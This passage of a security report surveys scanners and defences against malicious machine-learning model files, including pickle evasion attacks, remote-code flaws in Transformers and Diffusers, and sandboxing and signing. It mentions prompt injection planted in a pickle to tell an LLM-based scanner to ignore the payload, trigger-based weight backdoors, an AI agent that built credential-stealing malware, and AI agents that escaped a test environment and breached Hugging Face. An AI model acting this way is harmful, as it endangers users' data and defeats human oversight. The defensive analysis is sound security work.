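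Liu and colleagues searched for such functions in Python's standard library and in NumPy, SymPy and pandas, three packages that many machine-learning users already have. Their tool, PickleCloak, found 1,785 functions that contain a risky operation and kept the 447 in which the caller's input appeared to reach that operation. A language model then wrote a test call for each one, ran it, and used any error message to try again.

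This process produced 104 usable functions, and the researchers found 29 more by hand. Of these 133 functions, 68 can run arbitrary code, and most of the rest read or write files. ModelScan missed all 133, and PickleScan missed 98%, both in its open-source version and on Hugging Face. Protect AI's online scanner did best but missed 89%.

The researchers found none of these functions in the 100 most downloaded Hugging Face models in December 2025. Four of those models used functions that were on neither of PickleScan's lists, but all of those functions were harmless. PickleScan leaves users to judge such functions, which is difficult because a dangerous one can have an innocent name. Users who see many warnings about harmless functions may also stop reading them.

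### Allowlists

An allowlist also relies on function names. It catches attacks that nobody predicted, but it flags harmless models that use an unlisted function.

Trail of Bits built an allowlist for Fickling from the imports in 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories. The list excludes any import that can run code, fetch other Python objects, access an object's attributes or start another deserialisation.

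Fickling applies this list while a program is loading a file, and stops at the first import that isn't permitted. In Trail of Bits' own test, it caught every malicious file and accepted 99% of the clean ones. The clean files and the files used to build the list both came from public Hugging Face repositories, so less common models would probably cause more false alarms. The malicious files were clean files with payloads added.

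Other studies report far worse results for Fickling. It flagged 99.5% of the harmless files it could process in Qin and colleagues' test, and 2,834 of 3,000 in Pradhan and colleagues' test. These studies appear to have used Fickling's general check for pickles, which permits few of the functions models need, so their results do not contradict the 99% figure for the model allowlist.

An allowlist can also be too broad. Chhabria writes that Fickling's general check treated the whole Python standard library as likely safe, with some listed exceptions. A pickle could use a standard module to open a network connection and still be rated "likely safe".

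ModelAudit also starts from an allowlist. Chhabria reports that, after several rounds of corrections on real models, it produced no false positives in a final test on 100 models. This result does not rule out a false-positive rate of 3%, because a scanner with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false positives on 100 models.

The result also depends on what counts as a false positive. ModelAudit gave a critical rating to two GPT models that call `_load_from_bytes`, and Chhabria counts both as correct detections. PyTorch itself uses that function to restore pickled tensors, so the rating is weak evidence that the file's maker meant harm, though it is defensible as a warning that the file can run code.

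### When a permitted name refers to altered code

Because a pickle only names the functions it uses, a scanner that approves a name has not checked the code behind it. Pradhan and colleagues used this gap in ShadowPickle, a set of three attacks. They made 1,000 test files for each attack by adding payloads to popular language models:

- **Third-party package.** The pickle calls a function from a little-known Python package that can run commands. The victim has to install the package first.
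- **Accompanying file.** The pickle calls a function in a Python file that the attacker distributes with the model.
- **Altered library.** The pickle uses OrderedDict, a standard collection type that is on many allowlists. The victim has already installed a package that replaces Python's OrderedDict with a version that runs any text it receives.

The table shows how many files each tool flagged or refused. ModelTracer, a tool by Casey and colleagues, loads each file and records its requests to the operating system.

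| Tool | Third-party package (of 1,000) | Accompanying file (of 1,000) | Altered library (of 1,000) | Harmless files (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan 0.0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan 0.8.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling 0.1.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The altered-library attack succeeded in 3,140 of 5,000 tests, which the researchers report as a 63% evasion rate. Fickling's perfect score means little because Fickling also flagged 94% of the harmless files.

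The researchers describe ShadowPickle as evading ten scanners and four model hubs, but the 63% covers only the five tools in the table. The other five are Hugging Face's scanners, which the researchers tested on a few example files. None of these five flagged the basic altered-library attack, and only PickleScan marked the other two attacks as suspicious. Hugging Face was the only one of the four hubs that scanned the uploads. OpenCSG has a scanner but did not scan them, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models.

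Weights-only loading refused 39 of the altered-library files by accident, because their payloads tried to change the state of an ordinary dictionary, which this mode forbids. When the researchers moved the payload earlier in the file, the mode refused none of them.

This bypasses weights-only loading, but an attacker gains little from it because the victim must first install the attacker's package, which could itself contain the payload and run it on import. The bypass can affect only users who install packages from sources they don't trust. However, some model pages ask users to install additional packages. Of the 3,000 most liked text-generation repositories, 31 had a file listing packages to install.

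The researchers wrote a fix that checks whether a standard library, such as the one containing OrderedDict, was loaded from an unexpected folder. With this check, weights-only loading refused all 3,000 malicious files, and the number of harmless files it refused stayed at only 54. A scanner on a hub cannot run this check because it has no access to the user's computer.

### Tracing how a file uses each function

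A list of names will be wrong about some files that use getattr, whichever way it classifies that function. Data-flow analysis instead follows values through the pickle to see what each function receives and what happens to its result. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, does this in four steps:

1. It starts the loader that the user intends to use, such as torch.load, and intercepts each pickle before any of its opcodes run.
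2. It imitates the routine opcodes. When an opcode would import or call an unlisted function, or change an object outside the model, DITTO records the operation and puts a placeholder on the stack.
3. It works backwards from each recorded operation to find the earlier steps that it depends on, and discards the rest.
4. It gives these steps to a language model, which decides whether they look like normal reconstruction of a model.

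DITTO reduced the trace of one malicious file from 258 steps to two. In those steps, the file called eval, a function that evaluates text as Python code, on a string supplied by the attacker. DITTO accepted a YOLO model that PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling had all flagged, because the trace showed getattr fetching an ordinary method of an image-detection layer.

| Scanner | Files processed (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time |
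|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 seconds |

The method can miss an attack if the tracer models an opcode incorrectly. Chhabria describes a flaw in Fickling that let a pickle make a call, discard the result, and leave no sign of the call in Fickling's reconstruction. Fickling could rate such a file "likely safe" even if it opened a reverse shell.

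Pickle can also look up functions by number in a table that is normally empty. Qin and colleagues made two test files that add a function to this table and then call it by its number. ModelScan missed both. PickleScan flagged them only because they used an unfamiliar module, and did not identify which function they would call.

A trace can also cause false alarms if the rule for judging it is crude. To reduce Fickling's false alarms, Pradhan and colleagues added the names permitted by weights-only loading to its general allowlist. The number fell only from 2,834 to 2,374, and Fickling's data-flow analysis produced 2,370 of the remaining alarms.

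DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model in the last step. The standard version uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash and produced 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven, the model's explanation called the file harmless but its final answer was "likely malicious". In the other 13, the trace did not contain enough information to determine whether the file was malicious. GPT-4.1-nano produced only three false alarms but missed 24 malicious files, mainly harmless demonstrations of an attack. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite made no errors.

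An attacker could also put instructions in the pickle for the language model to ignore the payload. DITTO detected the attack in the researchers' preliminary test of this, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might work. DITTO also opens the file with the real loader, so it is not purely static and is exposed to any bugs in the loader's parser.

### Learned classifiers

SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, does not look at function names or arguments. Its evidence is the share of a file's opcodes that are of each type:

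share of opcode *i* = number of times *i* appears / total number of opcodes.

The researchers trained several classifiers on these shares, using 648 harmless and 79 malicious files they labelled by hand. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It correctly classified 87.5% of the malicious files and 96.9% of the harmless ones in the test set.

The paper compares an F1 score of 90% for SafePickle with 63% for Fickling, the best of the existing scanners. SafePickle's 90% appears to be the average of its scores for recognising malicious files (82%) and harmless ones (98%). The scores for PickleScan and ModelScan cover only malicious files, so 82% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

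A learned classifier may do badly on files that differ from its training data. On an outside collection of 255 harmless and 82 malicious files, SafePickle caught 93% of the malicious files but also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. The paper reports an F1 score of 81% for SafePickle on this collection, below PickleScan's 87%. The 81% seems too high, since the stated error rates and file counts imply about 59%.

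SafePickle detected all nine files that the researchers rebuilt from Liu and colleagues' work on evading scanners, as well as five real malicious files. These samples are too small to establish a detection rate. An attacker could also exploit SafePickle's use of opcode shares, because adding one lookup and one call to a pickle with 10,000 opcodes changes each share by only about 0.01 percentage points. Ohayon and colleagues leave tests against deliberately altered opcode shares to future work.

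### Which gaps developers have fixed

Developers have since closed many of the gaps in these lists. Protect AI blocked the functions that Liu and colleagues reported. PickleScan's developers acknowledged the report but were still working on it when the paper appeared. When Pradhan and colleagues later tested scanners on 57 of the PickleCloak files, PickleScan 0.0.32 flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none.

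Liu and colleagues also found ways to interrupt a scan, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* lists a fix in PickleScan 0.0.27 that appears to address one of them. GitLab's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) reports that PickleScan's denylist lacked a standard-library function for starting programs, and links to version 0.0.33 for the fix.

In March 2026, Chhabria and colleagues published three more gaps in PickleScan. The most serious, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, involved a standard-library function that takes a function's name as text and returns that function. A pickle could use it to obtain a forbidden function while showing PickleScan only the name of the permitted lookup function. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456*, which seems to describe the same flaw, lists version 1.0.4 as fixed. It also suggests that PickleScan treat unknown functions as dangerous or switch to an allowlist.

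Trail of Bits fixed the gaps that Chhabria's team reported in Fickling, mostly in versions 0.1.7 to 0.1.9. Pradhan and colleagues tested older versions of both tools, so their results do not describe the current ones exactly. They report no released fix for ShadowPickle. Adding names to a denylist could block particular third-party packages but not an altered library, because legitimate models need the name that appears in the file.

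### Why reported false-alarm rates differ

Three studies give very different false-positive rates for the same scanners:

| Scanner | Qin and colleagues | Pradhan and colleagues | Ohayon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 100% |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Fickling | 99.5% | 94.5% | 14.3% |

Pradhan and colleagues checked that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged any of their harmless files. Those scanners include versions of PickleScan and ModelScan, so the two tools were almost certain to have false-positive rates close to zero. Qin and colleagues included 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". These make up only 2% of their harmless sample, so most of PickleScan's 28.7% false-positive rate must have another cause. One likely cause is that Qin and colleagues counted PickleScan's warnings about unknown functions as alarms.

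The 100% figures are harder to explain. Ohayon and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged only about 7% of harmless files in the outside collection, so their own sample may have contained unusually many files with suspicious imports. ModelScan flagged every harmless file in both collections, which suggests that Ohayon and colleagues interpreted its output differently from the other researchers.

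The share of files that weights-only loading rejects also varies with the sample. It was 1.8% for the popular language models that Pradhan and colleagues tested, 15% for Hugging Face files in the estimate that Ohayon and colleagues cite, and 37.7% in another test that Liu and colleagues cite. A company would get the most useful rate by running the scanner on the kinds of models it uses.

### Small error rates on a large hub

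Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. MalHug found 91 malicious models among about 705,000, or one in 7,747. At that rate, a hub with 3 million models would have 387 malicious ones. If *p* is the share of models that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of flagged models that are malicious = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

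The table applies this formula to the hub, using Qin and colleagues' results for three of the scanners and Trail of Bits' own test for Fickling's allowlist. The figures hold only if each scanner can process every model.

| Scanner | Malicious models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Malicious share of flagged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 387 | 21,000 | 1 in 55 |
| Fickling's model allowlist | 387 | 30,000 | 1 in 79 |
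| ModelScan | 354 | 147,000 | 1 in 416 |
| PickleScan | 387 | 861,000 | 1 in 2,226 |

On the hub, DITTO would find every malicious model, but 54 of every 55 alarms would be false. Its error rates would be the same as in the researchers' test, but its F1 score would fall from 0.966 to about 0.04 because malicious files are far rarer on the hub than in the test, where they made up 9% of files. Ali and Case's search of new uploads also produced mostly unconfirmed alarms, with only about one in seventy flagged models confirmed as malicious.

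MalHug could count only the malicious models it detected, so the true number is uncertain. If there were ten times the number it detected, about one in six of DITTO's alarms would be correct. Many models contain no pickle, so a pickle scanner would raise fewer false alarms on a real hub than the table shows.

At the rate of malicious models MalHug found, a scanner that caught all of them could flag no more than about one harmless model in 7,700 for half its alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate was that low, researchers would have to scan about 23,000 harmless models without a false alarm. Qin and colleagues tested 959 harmless files, and Pradhan and colleagues tested 3,000.

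False alarms are easier to manage for a company that uses few models. If it scanned 20 a month with DITTO, it could expect about one false alarm every seven months. If malicious models were as rare there as on the hub, an alarm would be no more likely to be correct, but someone could examine each flagged file by hand.

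## What a file scan cannot settle and what is used alongside it

A scanner could not predict the effect of every model file even if it parsed each one exactly as the loader does and knew what every library function did. In addition, some of the code that runs when a user loads a model is not in the model file. Careful users therefore combine scanning with other measures, such as converting files to a safer format or loading them on an isolated machine.

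### Why no scanner can judge all code

No program can correctly predict, for every other program, whether it will do a particular thing, such as delete a file. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes the file if the checker predicts that it won't, and leaves the file alone otherwise. Either prediction would be wrong. Alan Turing published an argument of this kind in 1936, and it applies to pickle files because a pickle can call a function that runs any Python code.

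Many programs are still easy to judge, and a scanner can reject the ones it cannot analyse. But a scanner that never misses a harmful program has to reject some harmless ones.

A file's effect also depends on things outside it. A name in a pickle refers to whatever code the loading machine has under that name, and the altered-library attack of Pradhan and colleagues used this to get past scanners. Code can also download further instructions when it runs. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes an upload that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and told users to run an accompanying script. The script fetched and ran a command from a public text-sharing site, which led to the installation of a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker could change the command without touching the repository, so even a perfect scan of the script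 could not have shown what it would do later.

Popularity is poor evidence that a model is safe. This repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers, and 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names fitted one of two automatic patterns.

### Python code beside the weights

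Hugging Face's Transformers library loads a model with the function `from_pretrained`, which reads config.json and normally builds the model from the library's own code. If a model has a kind of layer that Transformers lacks, its developer can put Python files in the repository and name them in config.json. Loading the model then runs those files with all the user's permissions, but only if the user has turned on the setting `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default.

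*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was higher on two smaller hubs, OpenCSG (3.2%) and ModelScope (4.65%). Some important models, including DeepSeek-R1, contain custom code, so a policy of never turning on the setting that lets it run can rule out models that people want.

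The researchers ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories they had collected. None reported anything in the code that would run during loading. This is weak evidence that the code was safe, because these tools mainly examine model files.

General tools for checking source code were not much more informative. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which are common and usually harmless error checks. YARA, which searches for known malware patterns, flagged 7%, and more than four-fifths of its matches were to the signature of a 3D drawing format.

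Users often misunderstand what this setting allows. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions of it and its equivalent on PyTorch Hub, and found that many developers thought the setting only let the library load metadata.

### A configuration field that ran code

For about six months, a repository could run code even if the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains the flaw, CVE-2026-4372. Transformers copied every field in config.json into its own settings, including internal ones that only the library was supposed to set. One of these internal settings selects the code for attention, the operation that relates different parts of a language model's input to each other. If its value looked like a Hugging Face repository name, Transformers downloaded a Python package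 from that repository and imported it.

The malicious code was in the second repository. A scan of every file in the first would have found only a short string in config.json, and the scanner could not have flagged it as dangerous unless it had been programmed to account for how Transformers used that field.

The attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package named kernels. Pluto Security counts 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions between August 2025 and March 2026, but only 1.7 million downloads of kernels. It argues that kernels is common on the servers that hold the most valuable passwords and data. That may be true, but far fewer installations were exposed than the 232 million figure suggests.

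Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every earlier version as affected, while Pluto Security says the vulnerable code first appeared in version 4.56.0. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

### The Diffusers flaws

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, and it has the same `trust_remote_code` setting. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) describe three vulnerabilities that bypassed it. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a repository, then chose which code to load in a separate step. If the check missed a file that the loading step recognised as custom code, the file ran without the user's permission.

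In CVE-2026-44827, the loader could run a file that the earlier check did not look for. A user can name a custom pipeline, which is code that connects the parts of a model. If the user named none, the loader turned Python's empty value, None, into the file name None.py and ran any file in the repository with that name.

CVE-2026-44513 covers three related cases. In one, the user took a model from one repository and a pipeline from another, and Diffusers looked for the pipeline's code in the model repository's file list. In the other two, the model was already in a local folder, so Diffusers had nothing to download and never reached the check.

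CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration file, checked it, and then fetched the rest of the repository with a second request. By default, each request took the latest version, so the repository's owner could add custom code between them. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests. An attacker could not reliably hit a chosen user, but could change the repository repeatedly and catch whoever happened to be downloading it:

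average number of users caught per change = first-time downloads per second × 0.3.

A repository with 100,000 first-time downloads a day gets about 1.16 per second, so the attacker would catch about one user for every three changes. With 1,000 a day, catching one user would take nearly 300 changes. Users who already had all the files were not at risk.

Zaban and Shani describe all of these as cases in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used. Only CVE-2026-45804 fits that description. The others are closer to parser disagreements, except that both readings come from the same library.

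Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed all three vulnerabilities around 1 May 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the release moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. The Hacker News reports that the developers advise people who cannot upgrade to search local copies of models for unexpected Python files.

Zaban and Shani also found a timing problem in Transformers that affects users who turn on `trust_remote_code`. Some of its loading functions look up the latest version again before fetching the Python files, so a user may run newer code than they reviewed. Transformers prints a warning but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, though Zaban and Shani do not mention a fix.

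### The November 2026 credential thefts

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports on a campaign that JFrog discovered. On 24 November, a new account uploaded what looked like a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 model. Its config.json pointed to Python files that stole passwords and access tokens from the server loading the model. The attacker also put the same payload in two pickle files and wrote a chat template that tried to escape the Jinja2 sandbox.

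PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks those pickles, and the Transformers sandbox blocks the template. On an up-to-date installation, only the Python files would have worked, and only with `trust_remote_code` on.

The payload sent the stolen data to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that blocks traffic to unknown websites might not stop this, because its servers need access to Hugging Face to download models. ThreatRoundup recommends blocking uploads to the site from those servers while still allowing downloads.

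JFrog concluded that an AI agent named ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the payload on its own machine and published its own keys and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second malicious repository that contained no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of victims.

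### Behaviour learned in the weights

A model can cause harm without any executable content. An attacker can train it to give wrong answers or write insecure code when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. Such a backdoor has the same effect as the altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested, but it is spread across weights that look like any others instead of being written in readable text.

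A scanner can recognise an exact copy of a known backdoored model by its hash, but it cannot reliably find a new one from the file alone. Testing the model may reveal the backdoor if a tester happens to use the trigger. Converting the file, restricting its loader or isolating it while it loads does not remove a backdoor. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats altered weights as a separate problem that needs its own defences.

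### Converting to safetensors

Converting a pickle-based model to safetensors produces a weights file with no instructions in it. But the converter has to read the pickle first, so a malicious pickle can run code on the machine that does the conversion. That code could alter the weights the converter writes, and the resulting files would still be valid safetensors. On a shared service, it might also reach other people's models. The converter should therefore use weights-only loading where possible and run on an isolated machine that handles one model at a time.

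Converting a model to safetensors affects only its weights. The repository can still contain a malicious Python file, and developers often keep the original pickle for older programs. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering both formats received 1.7 billion downloads a month. Someone who converts a model for safety should delete the pickle from their own copy, or a program may still load it.

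Pickle seems to be becoming less common in new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found it in about 9% of newer repositories of similar popularity. The two studies may have counted files differently, but the gap is large. Kellas and colleagues still expect pickle files to persist, partly because people who adapt a safetensors model often add a pickle file of their training settings.

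### PickleBall and other restricted loaders

PyTorch's weights-only mode uses the same default allowlist for every model. PickleBall, a system by Kellas and colleagues, generates a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library from that library's source code.

PickleBall starts from the class of model that the user expects to load. If the class has its own `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and moves on to the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class and moves on to its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It continues until it finds no new types. During loading, a file can fetch only the permitted names and call only a smaller set of functions.

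If a file fetches a name that is not permitted, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder that causes an error only when something uses it. Many models contain training details that are not needed later, so these models can still load and run.

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with three other tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models:

| Tool | Malicious models blocked or flagged (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
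|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |
| PyTorch weights-only loading | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
| ModelScan | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) |

All 95 harmless models that weights-only loading refused came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. Its refusal rate therefore depends mainly on how many models from those libraries a sample contains.

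PickleBall's advantage also varies by library. It loaded 17 of the 18 flair models but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models, mostly because the YOLO files refer to the same function by inconsistent names. A company that uses YOLO would still need another way to load most of its models.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but the sample is small enough that it could still miss up to about 3.5% of similar files. None of the 84 was designed to evade PickleBall. An attacker who knew a library's allowlist could look for a harmful combination of permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

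Ohayon and colleagues object that PickleBall needs a complicated setup for every library and depends on models already known to be harmless. The second objection seems mistaken, since PickleBall builds its allowlists from source code and Kellas and colleagues used harmless models only to test it. The first is stronger, because although PickleBall analysed each of the study's 16 libraries in less than 30 seconds, the researchers first had to edit the source code of five by hand.

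### Loading in a sandbox

A sandbox limits what a payload can reach. If the sandbox has no network connection and contains no passwords or private data, a payload that runs there can steal little and can't send it anywhere. This protection works even when nobody recognises the payload, and it covers Python files as well as pickles.

An inspector can also use a sandbox to watch what a model does, but this is less dependable. ModelTracer missed 40 of the 84 malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' test because it raised an alarm only for four requests to the operating system, which cover starting a program, using the network and changing a file's permissions. It therefore missed payloads that only read or wrote files. A longer list would catch more of these payloads but would also flag some ordinary models, since loading any model involves reading files.

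Some payloads behave differently when they detect a test. The program that HiddenLayer analysed looked for signs of a virtual machine, including a small disk, little memory and few processors. If a company tests a pickle in a sandbox and then loads it on an ordinary server, the payload could run for the first time on that server. It is safer to keep running the model in isolation, or to extract the weights in the sandbox and use only those.

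The sandbox must also be isolated from other systems. In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face through a machine that processed uploaded datasets. Elastic reports that the attackers, AI agents that had escaped an OpenAI test environment, used untrusted dataset settings to run code on that machine and then collected passwords. According to Zaban and Shani, the agents then reached several of Hugging Face's internal computing clusters. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models.

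### Pinning and signing

A scan result applies only to the version scanned. The repository's owner can change the files later, as Mir2k did with its chat templates, and so can someone who steals the owner's password. Pinning prevents such a change from reaching the user unnoticed. The user records the commit identifier or the file's SHA-256 hash at the time of the scan and loads only files that match it.

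Pinning would have prevented the Diffusers timing attack, because both requests would have fetched the same commit. It does not help if the pinned version is already malicious, and it may keep a user on a version with a known flaw. It also covers only what the user pins. In CVE-2026-4372, the package came from another repository, which could have changed while the model's own files stayed the same. A repository's Python code may also download other files without pinning them. Bandit flagged unpinned downloads 3,803 times in the Hugging Face code that Siddiq and colleagues studied.

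A digital signature adds information about where a file came from. The publisher calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly those bytes. If the publisher keeps the key separate from their Hugging Face account, someone who takes over the account cannot sign an altered model with it.

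A signature does not show that a file is safe. An attacker can sign malware with their own key, and an honest publisher can sign a model without noticing a payload in it. Similarly, Siddiq and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's badges for verified organisations confirm an organisation's identity, not that anyone has audited its models.

### Measures for an individual user

Someone who downloads a few models can avoid most of these risks by choosing safetensors files from the original developer and leaving `trust_remote_code` off. They also need at least Transformers 5.3.0, Diffusers 0.38.0 and PyTorch 2.6.

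If a model needs custom code, the user can read the Python files and pin the commit. Few people can reliably judge a thousand lines of unfamiliar code, so running the model on a temporary cloud machine with no passwords on it is more practical for most users. The same precaution applies to instructions to run a script or paste a command, which were the final step in both the HiddenLayer case and the Mir2k campaign.

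### Measures for a company registry

A company can check each model once and have all its employees load the approved copy. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Download a fixed commit to an isolated machine.
2. Scan every file, and send any inconclusive result to a reviewer.
3. Read the configuration and any Python code, including references to other repositories.
4. Convert pickles to safetensors, or test whether they load with PickleBall or in weights-only mode.
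5. Load and run the model without network access, and record what it does.
6. Store the approved files, record their hashes and sign them with the company's own key.
7. Allow production servers to load models only from this registry.

The company's signature means more than a publisher's because it shows that a model has passed these checks. The last step needs care with file paths. Checkmarx warns that Transformers can mistake a local path such as "checkpoints/some-model" for the name of a Hugging Face repository, which an attacker could register. Setting `local_files_only` prevents this.

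### Measures for a public hub

A hub cannot ban pickle without removing many legitimate models, but it can scan each new version, show users which commit the result applies to, and verify publishers' signatures. It can also extend its scans to configuration files and Python code, the main attack routes in CVE-2026-4372 and the JFrog case. Any machine that opens uploaded files needs strict isolation, as the July break-in showed.

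A hub could have people review code before publishing it. OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models, does this for every contribution, but Siddiq and colleagues counted only 16 repositories there. On Hugging Face, users created 4,898 repositories with custom code in April 2025, the busiest month in the study. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 2,450 hours, or a month of full-time work for about fifteen people. Reviewing later changes would take more time, but many repositories adapt the same few models, so reviewers could skip code identical to files they had approved.
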